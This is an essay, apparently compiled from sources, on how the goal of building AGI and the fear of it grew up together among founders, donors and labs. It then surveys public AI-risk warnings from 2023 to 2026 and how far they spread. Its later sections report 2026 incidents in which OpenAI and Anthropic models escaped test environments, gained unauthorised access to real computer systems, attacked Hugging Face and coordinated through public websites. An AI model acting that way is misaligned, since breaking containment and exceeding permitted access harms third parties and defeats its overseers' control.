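Many of the people who developed the argument for existential risk also wanted to build the machines it concerns. Yudkowsky co-founded an institute to create a superintelligence before he warned of the dangers of one. Ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machines might end humanity. These cases suggest that AGI has long had a reputation for danger because the people who made it a goal also feared it, and brought that fear to the companies they founded or funded. Documents from 1997 to 2022 support this explanation fairly well for the companies, but less well for the term "AGI" and the warning.

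### Gubrud's automated war machine

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms control. Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, wrote it for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in almost any industrial or military operation. He did not require the systems to be conscious, only to be able to do work such as running a mine or planning a battle.

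Gubrud argued that human weakness had restrained past arms races. Engineers get tired and go home, and soldiers resist fighting senseless wars. If computers replaced them, a country could have a war machine that built its own weapons and obeyed orders "without delay or resistance". He worried even more about combining such systems with self-replicating factories, which might double in number every fifteen minutes. A country that started one doubling late would have half as many weapons as its rival, so each side would feel pressure to start first and perhaps to strike first.

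Gubrud also knew of the fear that machines would escape human control. He cited a 1993 essay by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who had warned of the "physical extinction of the human race" (Burden and colleagues, 2023, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*). Gubrud was more frightened that such a technology might be committed to warfare and divided against itself. He proposed disarmament, a treaty against weapons in space and eventually a single international security system.

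The term therefore came with a warning from the start, but Gubrud's warning differs from the extinction framing in its cause and remedy. He blamed rival states, not misaligned machines, and he was not trying to build AGI. Later writers did not get the term from him, so his paper cannot be why they connected AGI with extinction.

### An institute founded to build a superintelligence

In July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In its own history, MIRI says its original goal was "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". In 2001 the Foresight Institute, a group promoting nanotechnology, posted a notice in which Yudkowsky gave the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity". The singularity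 was the point at which self-improving machines would make technological change too fast for people to foresee. The Singularity Institute planned to design and teach a self-improving "seed AI" that would become the first mind beyond the human level.

The same notice mentioned "Friendly AI", meaning AI with goals that make it benevolent. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described the aim of AI research as creating a human-equivalent or "transhuman" mind, and asked whether such a mind would help or harm the world. At this stage he treated benevolence as a design problem that the builders could solve, and the institute still planned to build the AI itself.

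MIRI dates its turn towards alignment to between 2000 and 2003, when Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligence would not come to share human values by itself. The institute took more than a decade after that to give up the goal of building AGI, and Burden and colleagues find it unclear when it stopped trying to speed up advanced AI. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes mission statements from its tax filings and elsewhere that show the gradual change. In 2007 the institute still aimed at "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence". In 2010 it added the aim of improving humanity's chances of surviving future technologies. By 2013 it proposed to build a smarter-than-human system itself only "as necessary". MIRI now wants all AI development to stop until somebody solves the alignment problem.

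Bostrom also combined the goal with the warning. His 2002 paper on existential risks listed a badly programmed superintelligence among many other dangers, including nuclear war, engineered pathogens and asteroids. In his example, a machine asked to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. But he had also co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, which favoured using technology to overcome human limits. In a 2003 paper he suggested that humanity might be safer if superintelligence arrived before advanced nanotechnology, because it could help prevent other catastrophes.

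In 2008 Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. The book gave the warning an academic publisher when most of the discussion took place on mailing lists and blogs. Yudkowsky's chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, drafted by August 2006, began with the danger that people would decide too early that they understood AI. Its best-known sentence describes an AI that neither loves nor hates you, but you are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". As the title indicates, Yudkowsky still presented AI as a possible protection against other risks as well as a risk itself.

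### How AGI got its name a second time

The people who made "AGI" a common term wanted to distinguish their research from the rest of AI. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel (2011) recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Its provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial because a chess program is real AI too. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's earlier use of the term only some years later.

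Goertzel also explains why he rejected "strong AI", the futurist Ray Kurzweil's preferred term. It implied that everyone else's systems were weak, which seemed insulting, and philosophers already used it for the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General" also recalled the *g* factor, the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure. None of these reasons concerns danger. MIRI's 2013 interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* gives the same account, in which the aim was to find a title that researchers would accept. Goertzel's dates are somewhat unreliable. He puts the book's publication in 2005, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* dates his popularisation of the term to 2007.

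The small community that used the new term soon overlapped with the one that worried about the technology. Goertzel became the Singularity Institute's director of research in 2007, and the institute supported OpenCog, his open-source project to build general intelligence. But in an October 2010 essay, "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", he disputed the institute's main warning, that AGI would almost certainly destroy humanity unless somebody first proved it safe. He thought researchers would learn more about safety by building early AGI systems than by theorising beforehand.

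### Most AI researchers avoided both subjects

Meanwhile, most AI researchers were working on narrower problems, such as recognising speech or recommending products. AI had a history of grand promises followed by disappointment and cuts in funding. Yudkowsky wrote in his 2006 draft that making stars out of hydrogen is also hard, but astronomers have a better reputation because they never promised to do it. A researcher who announced a plan for human-level intelligence risked looking like a crank, and predicting that the machine would kill everyone increased that risk.

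The most direct evidence of what established researchers thought comes from a 2009 meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American society, where participants discussed whether people could lose control of intelligent machines. Overall, they were sceptical about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control, but they supported more research on keeping complex systems predictable. Even people who worried about extinction from other causes were wary of such claims. Burden and colleagues note that the astronomer Martin Rees, who in a 2003 book gave civilisation about even odds of surviving the century, placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond the "visionary fringe".

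There were exceptions. Around 2001 the Foresight Institute's news site quoted a press report in which Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, agreed that extinction by a race of robots might be near. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig mentioned Yudkowsky and Friendly AI in the 2009 edition of their textbook, the most widely used in the field. But as late as March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, dismissed the danger by placing AGI far in the future, comparing worry about evil AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars.

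This silence helps explain how a small group came to supply so much of the public description of AGI. If most experts would not discuss human-level AI, journalists writing about it had to ask other people, and those willing to talk often hoped for it, feared it or both.

### Donors and DeepMind

Those people also had wealthy donors. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, began supporting the Singularity Institute in the winter of 2005–2006, when he matched up to $100,000 in donations. In 2006 the institute held its first Singularity Summit, a public conference at Stanford University. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create the internet phone service Skype, and another supporter matched up to $125,000 in donations in 2010 and 2011. These were small sums by Silicon Valley standards, but donating brought two technology investors into regular contact with people who thought AGI was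 possible and dangerous.

Demis Hassabis spoke at the summit in San Francisco in August 2010. According to a profile that the Society of Petroleum Engineers republished, he hesitated on stage before saying that he wanted to build "AGI", as if he had only just realised he was about to say it aloud. He founded DeepMind that year with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Thiel's investment fund became its first large backer, and Tallinn and Musk invested too.

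DeepMind's slogan, to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, expressed the goal without the warning. But in a 2011 interview on LessWrong, a community blog that Yudkowsky had set up, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", ahead of an engineered pathogen. He had proposed the name "AGI" and was by then trying to build it. Musk said in 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on AI, not to make a profit. When Google bought DeepMind that January, the founders made an ethics board one of the conditions of the sale.

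Over the following years, the same few donors and investors supported organisations that publicised the danger and companies that were trying to build AGI.

| Donor or investor | Organisations that studied or publicised the danger | Companies that aimed at general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | Singularity Institute | DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Jaan Tallinn | Singularity Institute; co-founder of the Future of Life Institute | DeepMind, Anthropic |
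| Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute | DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Dustin Moskovitz, partly through Open Philanthropy | MIRI, Future of Life Institute | OpenAI, Anthropic |

The overlap shows that the ideas and the money circulated among the same people, but it is weak evidence of why anyone invested. An investor might have hoped to make a company more careful, to get rich, or both.

### How the warning reached the public in 2014 and 2015

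Before 2014, newspaper readers seldom met the argument outside reviews of films and novels. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was the main exception. His 2000 essay in *Wired* magazine, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", named superintelligent robots, nanotechnology and engineered plagues as threats to human survival, according to a 2023 copy of Wikipedia's article *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence*. Joy wanted society to abandon some lines of research.

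On 1 May 2014 the British newspaper *The Independent* published an article by Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. A new film about AI, *Transcendence*, prompted the article. The four wrote that creating AI would be "the biggest event in human history" and might also be the last, unless people learned how to avoid the risks. They hoped AI might help end war, disease and poverty. They also complained that hardly anyone outside a few small non-profit institutes was studying the problem seriously, and they named MIRI as one of these institutes.

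Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer. It was a demanding book by a philosopher, with chapters on control methods and on how quickly an intelligence explosion might happen. In it, Bostrom compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb. The book still sold well, and Bill Gates praised it. Musk recommended it on Twitter in August, adding that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". In December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".

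These remarks were much shorter than the arguments behind them, and they reached more people. The article in *The Independent* covered both the benefits and the danger, but someone who saw only a headline about demons would have learned only of the danger. Neither Hawking, who was famous for his work on black holes, nor Musk, who was famous for cars and rockets, was an expert on AI. Russell was, but few people outside computer science had heard of him.

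After these remarks, Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in January 2015 for research on keeping AI beneficial, and in July the institute announced 37 grants. The institute had also held a conference in Puerto Rico that January, which MIRI co-organised, and afterwards published an open letter calling for research to make AI systems do what people want. Hassabis and other leading AI researchers signed it. The letter's wording, which included benefits as well as "pitfalls", was far milder than that of Musk's speeches, and this seems to have allowed mainstream researchers to join in.

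### From Altman's warning to OpenAI

In February 2015 Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, published *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more likely to cause a disaster but less likely to kill everyone. He did not expect the machine to hate people, any more than people hate the bacteria they wash off their hands. He recommended Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the subject. In a second post, reproduced in the forum post *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, he argued for regulation.

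Three months later he was planning to build it. In an email to Musk on 25 May, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he wrote that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" owned by a non-profit. The two men later discussed a "regulation letter" as well, The Verge reports from the exhibits in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, so the plan to build AI did not immediately replace the plan to regulate it.

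Altman treated the fear as a reason to start a company. His argument depends on two further beliefs, that nobody can prevent AGI and that it matters a great deal who builds it first. The founders' private emails are mostly about the second. Musk feared that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. In 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever raised the same concern about Musk, writing to him that the proposed company structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* recounts. This fear about which human will rule is closer to Gubrud's worry than to Yudkowsky's.

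When OpenAI's founders publicly announced it on 11 December 2015, they wrote that it was equally hard to imagine how much good "human-level AI" might do and how much harm it might cause "if built or used incorrectly". The announcement did not contain the words "AGI" or "extinction". Donors, including Musk, Altman and Thiel, committed $1 billion, though the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

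The announcement originally said that the founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted for the Future of Life Institute that day, includes this wording, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it a day later. The sentence now ends "as possible", without "safely", on the page that OpenAI displays under the original date. Someone who read only the current page might conclude that the founders had put no safety condition on openness.

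Critics within the circle thought the founders had drawn the wrong conclusion from the danger. Altman had said in an interview that many AI systems in many hands would restrain the occasional bad actor. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a post on a blog popular with LessWrong readers, objected that Musk and Altman kept discussing who would "use" a superintelligence, "as if it were a microwave". It argued that distributing such a machine widely does not help if nobody can control it. The objection is a fair response to what the two men said in that interview, but Altman's February post shows that he knew the argument about loss of control well.

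OpenAI's charter of April 2018 included both the official goal of building AGI and the warning about it. OpenAI promised that if a careful project that shared its values came close to AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project, typically when the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But it also held that safety advocacy alone would be insufficient and that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, which gave it a reason to race. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) described AGI as either "the Holy Grail or Pandora's Box", depending on whom one asked.

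In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) kept the mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity but dropped the pledge to stop competing, as Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals heres whats changing* (2026) also points out. He wrote instead that OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other AGI projects on serious safety problems before going further.

For most of this period, OpenAI's public language was milder than its founders' fears. *The OpenAI Mission*, a blog post Brockman wrote with Sutskever, named three worries: an AGI whose operator gave it the wrong goals, malicious people who subvert it, and an economy that grows without improving human lives. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence*, the company's official blog did not use the word "superintelligence" from 2015 to 2022.

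### Effective altruist money and Anthropic

Members of the effective altruism movement try to find where money and work do the most good. Some of the movement's donors came to regard AI as one of the best uses of their money, though the Singularity Institute did not easily persuade them. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later Open Philanthropy, discussed the institute with Tallinn in 2011. Dario Amodei, then a young physicist, joined their first phone call. A year later Karnofsky published a long critique questioning the institute's speculative approach and its ability to show results.

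Open Philanthropy nevertheless gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017. In March 2017 it also awarded OpenAI $30 million, eight times its grant to MIRI that year, as Timelines Wiki records, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Amodei was by then a senior researcher there. Open Philanthropy disclosed that he and Karnofsky shared a house and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. The grant supplied nearly a quarter of the roughly $130 million in donations that OpenAI's non-profit received in total. Commercial investment soon far exceeded these donations, with Microsoft investing $1 billion in 2019.

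Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first investment round, of $124 million, and Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Open Philanthropy's main funder, took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist donor who was later convicted of fraud, led a round of $580 million in 2022. Anthropic called itself an AI safety and research company and promised "more reliable, general AI systems" in the headline of its first funding announcement. Its founders reasoned, much as Altman had in 2015, that careful people should be among those leading the field, though the rivals they hoped to improve on now included OpenAI.

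### Whether the people who wanted AGI made it frightening

The evidence that the goal and the fear arose together is strong for the companies. Legg, Altman, Musk and Anthropic's founders all expressed serious concern about the technology they were building or funding. The order differs between two of the best-documented cases. Yudkowsky wanted to build a superintelligence and later came to fear it, while Altman expressed the fear first and used it months later as a reason to build AGI. The explanation is therefore incomplete if it treats the warning as a result of the pursuit of AGI, because at OpenAI the warning helped motivate that pursuit.

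Other people held only one of the two views. Goertzel wanted AGI, did more than anyone to spread the term, and rejected the Singularity Institute's claim about it. Kurzweil looked forward to the singularity. Gubrud, Joy and Hawking warned of danger without trying to build AGI, and Hawking probably reached more readers than all the mailing lists combined. The idea is also older than any of these circles. Burden and colleagues trace the fear of rebellious creations back to *Frankenstein*, and Good had already added the condition that his ultraintelligent machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to control it.

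The current talk of AGI and its risks descends partly from the Extropians, a group of futurists that formed in the 1980s. Yudkowsky posted his early plans to their mailing list. A speaker on the podcast The Last Invention maintains that all of this talk descends from them, but Good wrote in 1965 and Gubrud came to the subject through arms control. The circle around Yudkowsky, Bostrom and their donors gave an existing fear a technical argument and a vocabulary, and brought both to people with the money to start laboratories.

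None of this settles whether the fear was sound, because a warning can be right or wrong whatever the motive behind it. Founding statements are meant to attract staff and donors, and the private emails became public through a lawsuit in which each side chose what to emphasise. Both are good evidence of what the founders said but much weaker evidence of their motives.

The documents also cannot show what readers made of them. Many people who bought *Superintelligence* may never have finished it, and those who heard about Musk's demon may have laughed. MIRI credits the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and not the warnings of 2014 and 2015, with setting off a much wider discussion of extinction than any before.

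## The public warnings of 2023 to 2026 and how far each travelled

Less than four months after ChatGPT's public release, campaigners first published an open letter asking companies to stop training more powerful AI. Over the next three and a half years, researchers, campaigners and company leaders issued at least nine prominent warnings about advanced AI. Some drew far more attention than others, but more attention did not always bring more political action. A one-sentence statement appeared in May 2023, and within six months Britain had hosted an international summit and founded an institute to test AI models. In September 2026 a resignation post drew more than 100 million views, but by the end of that month the main bill in the US Senate had stalled and AI companies had agreed only to voluntary measures.

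### Letters, a resignation and a summit

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Early signatories included Musk, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited computer scientists. The letter covered propaganda and lost jobs as well as the possible loss of control of civilisation. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, but no leading laboratory paused.

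Geoffrey Hinton spoke with more authority on the subject than Musk or Hawking had in 2014. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, and he left Google at the start of May 2023 to speak freely. He told *The New York Times* that he used to think general AI was decades away but no longer did. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives Hinton's odds of a catastrophe caused by AI as 10% to 20%.

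On 30 May the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested using one sentence because more people could agree on it than on a long letter. In Entman's terms, the sentence defined a problem and implied a judgement but left out the cause and any particular remedy. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei could therefore sign it without promising to slow down. Hinton, Bengio and more than 100 professors of AI also signed. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said that bias, misinformation and cyberattacks were also urgent and that societies could manage several risks at once, but the only AI risk mentioned in the sentence was extinction.

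The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the statement and wrote that his government was looking at it "very carefully". Eight days after it appeared, he announced an international summit on AI safety. The statement probably contributed to that decision, though Sunak had already met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic the week before it came out.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration did not mention extinction. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced a similar body. In a speech in London on the summit's first day, Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, argued that a threat could also be existential for one person, such as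 an old man who lost his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm.

Congress held hearings and meetings but passed no law on AI safety. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) recounts that Altman asked senators for regulation in 2023, and that more than 60 senators attended private forums that produced a framework. The article's claim that Congress "ignored" Hinton and other early critics is too strong, since senators spent months on the subject. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models.

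### The turn away from "safety"

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, where they had led a team working on aligning superintelligence. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", in a post that drew 6.1 million views. He called building smarter-than-human machines inherently dangerous, but his complaint was about one company's priorities, and he gave no date or probability for human extinction. These are important differences from the resignation post of September 2026, although Lichtenberg calls the two nearly identical. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI.

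Meanwhile, governments were becoming less interested in safety as a theme. The next big summit, held in Paris in February 2025, was named the AI Action Summit. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety. About sixty countries supported the final declaration, but the United States and Britain declined to sign. A few days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the American government also dropped "Safety" from its institute's name.

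The British change was partly a retreat from the language of 2023, but the institute kept working on extreme risks. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also later funded alignment research. The present-harms framing of AGI lost the most from the renaming. Paris was a clearer defeat for the extinction framing, because ministers there discussed AI mainly as a source of growth and national advantage.

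Campaigners responded with stronger demands. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller. They argued that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that governments should agree to stop its development. In October the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. More than 100,000 people eventually signed it, including Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Donald Trump. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who had all signed the one-sentence statement of 2023, did not sign.

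When Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, he warned that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. According to Lichtenberg, his post drew about a million views and 5,000 reposts in 48 hours.

A collective warning came in July, after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed testing environment. In a letter, employees of the leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and founders of Anthropic, asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg reports more than 1,100 signatures, and Nolan (2026) reports more than 1,300 in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. The letter had many signatories with inside knowledge, some of them senior, and it followed a reported incident, so it is a useful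 comparison for what happened two months later.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He was much less well known than Hinton or Leike. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was not a marketing stunt, because he heard executives express more fear in private than to the press.

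Nolan quotes Coxon's view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Coxon thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt "locked in a race to get there first", because they expected any other winner to behave less responsibly. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. He urged researchers at AI laboratories to think about what the next few years would be like and to call for different conditions.

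Senior colleagues publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the probability of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic team leader, wrote that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could come in the next few years, and that more senior employees tended to be more worried (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

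These statements are strong evidence that some of the people closest to the technology believe it could cause human extinction, but much weaker evidence of how likely extinction is. Hubinger gave a personal estimate of the likelihood of something that has never happened, and The Next Web points out that many serious researchers put the figure far lower, some at practically zero. The four men's claims also differed slightly. Coxon's date was the end of the decade, about four years away, while Hubinger's estimate covered the next ten years. Marks included outcomes other than extinction.

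*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the post reached more than 100 million people overnight. Lichtenberg reports more than 100 million views within days, which is the safer description because one person can view a post several times. Either figure is at least sixteen times that for Leike's post and about a hundred times that for Sharma's.

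Coxon resigned in a week when a warning about AI was especially likely to be heard. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra five days earlier. Altman and other OpenAI leaders had just said that AI was entering a frightening phase, and on the Sunday the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that he favoured voluntary steps and binding rules to slow development. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters about a mathematical breakthrough and disclosed that it had begun training a significantly more powerful model. During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had broken out of tests and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In one of these cases, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

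The following Monday, AI-related shares fell worldwide after the heads of several large companies called for slower development, Rozen reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Politicians had already reacted by then. Rozen found that the response in Congress was broader than after earlier warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff and included members who seldom spoke about AI. Most of those calling for new rules were Democrats. Among the Republicans, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, called the risk "scary as hell", and Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session of the House. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of parliament proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

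| Date | Who spoke | Main claim | Reach | Political response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute, with Musk and Bengio | Laboratories should pause for six months | Over 30,000 signatures | No leading laboratory paused |
| May 2023 | Hinton | General AI is closer than he had thought, and dangerous | News coverage worldwide | Hard to separate from that of the next warning |
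| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety, with the heads of three AI companies | Extinction risk should be a global priority | Hundreds of prominent signatures | Sunak announced a summit eight days later |
| May 2024 | Leike | OpenAI puts products before safety | 6.1 million views | No new law or institution |
| September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares | Superintelligence would kill everyone | Bestselling book | No new law or institution |
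| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute, with Hinton and Bannon | Governments should ban superintelligence for now | Over 100,000 signatures | No new law or institution |
| February 2026 | Sharma | The world is in peril, from AI and other crises | About 1 million views in two days | No new law or institution |
| July 2026 | AI company employees | Government should support tools to pace development | Over 1,100 signatures | Senators were already drafting a bill |
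| September 2026 | Coxon, then Hubinger | AI could kill everyone within years | Over 100 million views | Both parties called for rules; Senate talks later stalled |

The figures for reach measure different things, since a signature shows agreement while a view shows only that the post appeared on somebody's screen. Even the three view counts may not be fully comparable, because X can change how widely it distributes posts.

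### Why Coxon's warning spread so much further

By September 2026, Marks could point to models that had hacked real companies without being asked to, whereas Hinton, when he left Google in 2023, had to ask people to imagine such things. Lawmakers also raised the incidents. Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face, and Senator Richard Blumenthal asked about reports that OpenAI's agents had used public websites to coordinate.

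But progress in AI does not explain the whole pattern. Models were much more capable in February 2026 than in May 2024, yet Sharma's post drew about a sixth as many views as Leike's. The July letter came right after an incident, but Lichtenberg found no comparable political response to it.

The confirmation by insiders may have mattered more. The News International credits Hubinger's reply for the attention from Congress, because lawmakers could not easily dismiss an Anthropic team leader as an activist. Other insiders, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, had mentioned extinction in 2023, but it was new for a serving head of alignment research to give a number and write that his employer had no plan. If his reply drove the post's spread, views should have risen sharply after he replied. If the post was already spreading just as fast, his reply explains the politicians' interest better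 than the 100 million views.

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public was already angry about the data centres AI companies need. When Hinton resigned, data centres were not a political issue. Several polling and research groups found that American opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned. In the first quarter of the year, local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. Over the summer, Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict new building. People who already distrusted AI companies may have been more willing to share an accusation against them.

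This explanation fits the timing, but someone who objects to a higher electricity bill need not believe that AI will kill everyone. It also does not explain why the extinction warning spread so widely when people could already complain about electricity. The evidence is American, so it does little to explain the reaction in Britain. The explanation would be stronger if people who opposed data centres before September turned out to have shared Coxon's post much more than others did.

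Politicians had electoral reasons to comment. Congressional elections were two months away, and possible 2028 presidential candidates were hurrying out proposals on AI, as Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). In a quieter year, the same post might have drawn as many views but fewer statements from senators.

### Availability cascades

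The remaining explanation, which does not depend on what Coxon said, is what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an availability cascade in 1999. In this process, a claim seems more and more plausible because people keep hearing it. People tend to judge a danger as likely when examples of it come easily to mind. Each person who expresses alarm makes the danger come to mind more easily for others, some of whom then express alarm too. Kuran and Sunstein wrote that some people join in because they treat other people's alarm as information, and some to avoid looking foolish or callous.

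A simple model shows how the first reason can mislead people who all reason sensibly. Suppose a danger is as likely to be real as not, and each person has private evidence that is right two times out of three. People decide in turn whether to raise the alarm, knowing what earlier people decided, and follow their own evidence when the two sides balance. If the first two raise the alarm, the third should too, even if the third person's own evidence points to safety, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone afterwards is in the same position, so their own evidence doesn't affect the outcome and their alarms add nothing to the first two. The crowd ends up wrong one time in five, compared with one time in three for a person acting alone.

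A cascade can therefore spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Lichtenberg rightly concludes that the size of Coxon's audience does not make his claim more credible than Hinton's or Sharma's. He adds that small accidents, such as which accounts share a post first, can start a cascade. This could explain how one warning drew a hundred times as many views as another without being proportionately better.

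Under the model, some endorsements also deserve more weight than others. A stranger who reposted Coxon added no evidence about AI, whereas Hubinger added some because he works on the problem and knows about research that outsiders cannot see. But Hubinger, Marks and Benton work for the same company and discuss the same results, so their agreement counts for less than agreement among three people who reached the conclusion separately.

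Later events could help separate the explanations. If Coxon's warning spread because of incidents and public hostility, other warnings from credible insiders should now reach large audiences too. If Coxon was mostly lucky, most of them should draw audiences closer in size to Leike's or Sharma's. Opinions that people copied from one another should also be fragile, and one well-publicised rebuttal might reverse them. Concern based on incidents should rise after another break-in and fall if years pass without one.

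Anonymous polls of AI researchers taken before and after September 2026 would show whether they were copying each other. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, so a cascade in 2026 cannot have created the worry among experts. It might still have created much of the apparent agreement among everyone else.

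The evidence so far better explains why 2026 was a good year for such a warning than why Coxon's in particular spread. The incidents and the anger about data centres would have helped anyone who spoke that summer, including the employees who signed the July letter. Hubinger's reply and chance are more plausible reasons why Coxon's post spread further than the letter.

### What governments did with the warning

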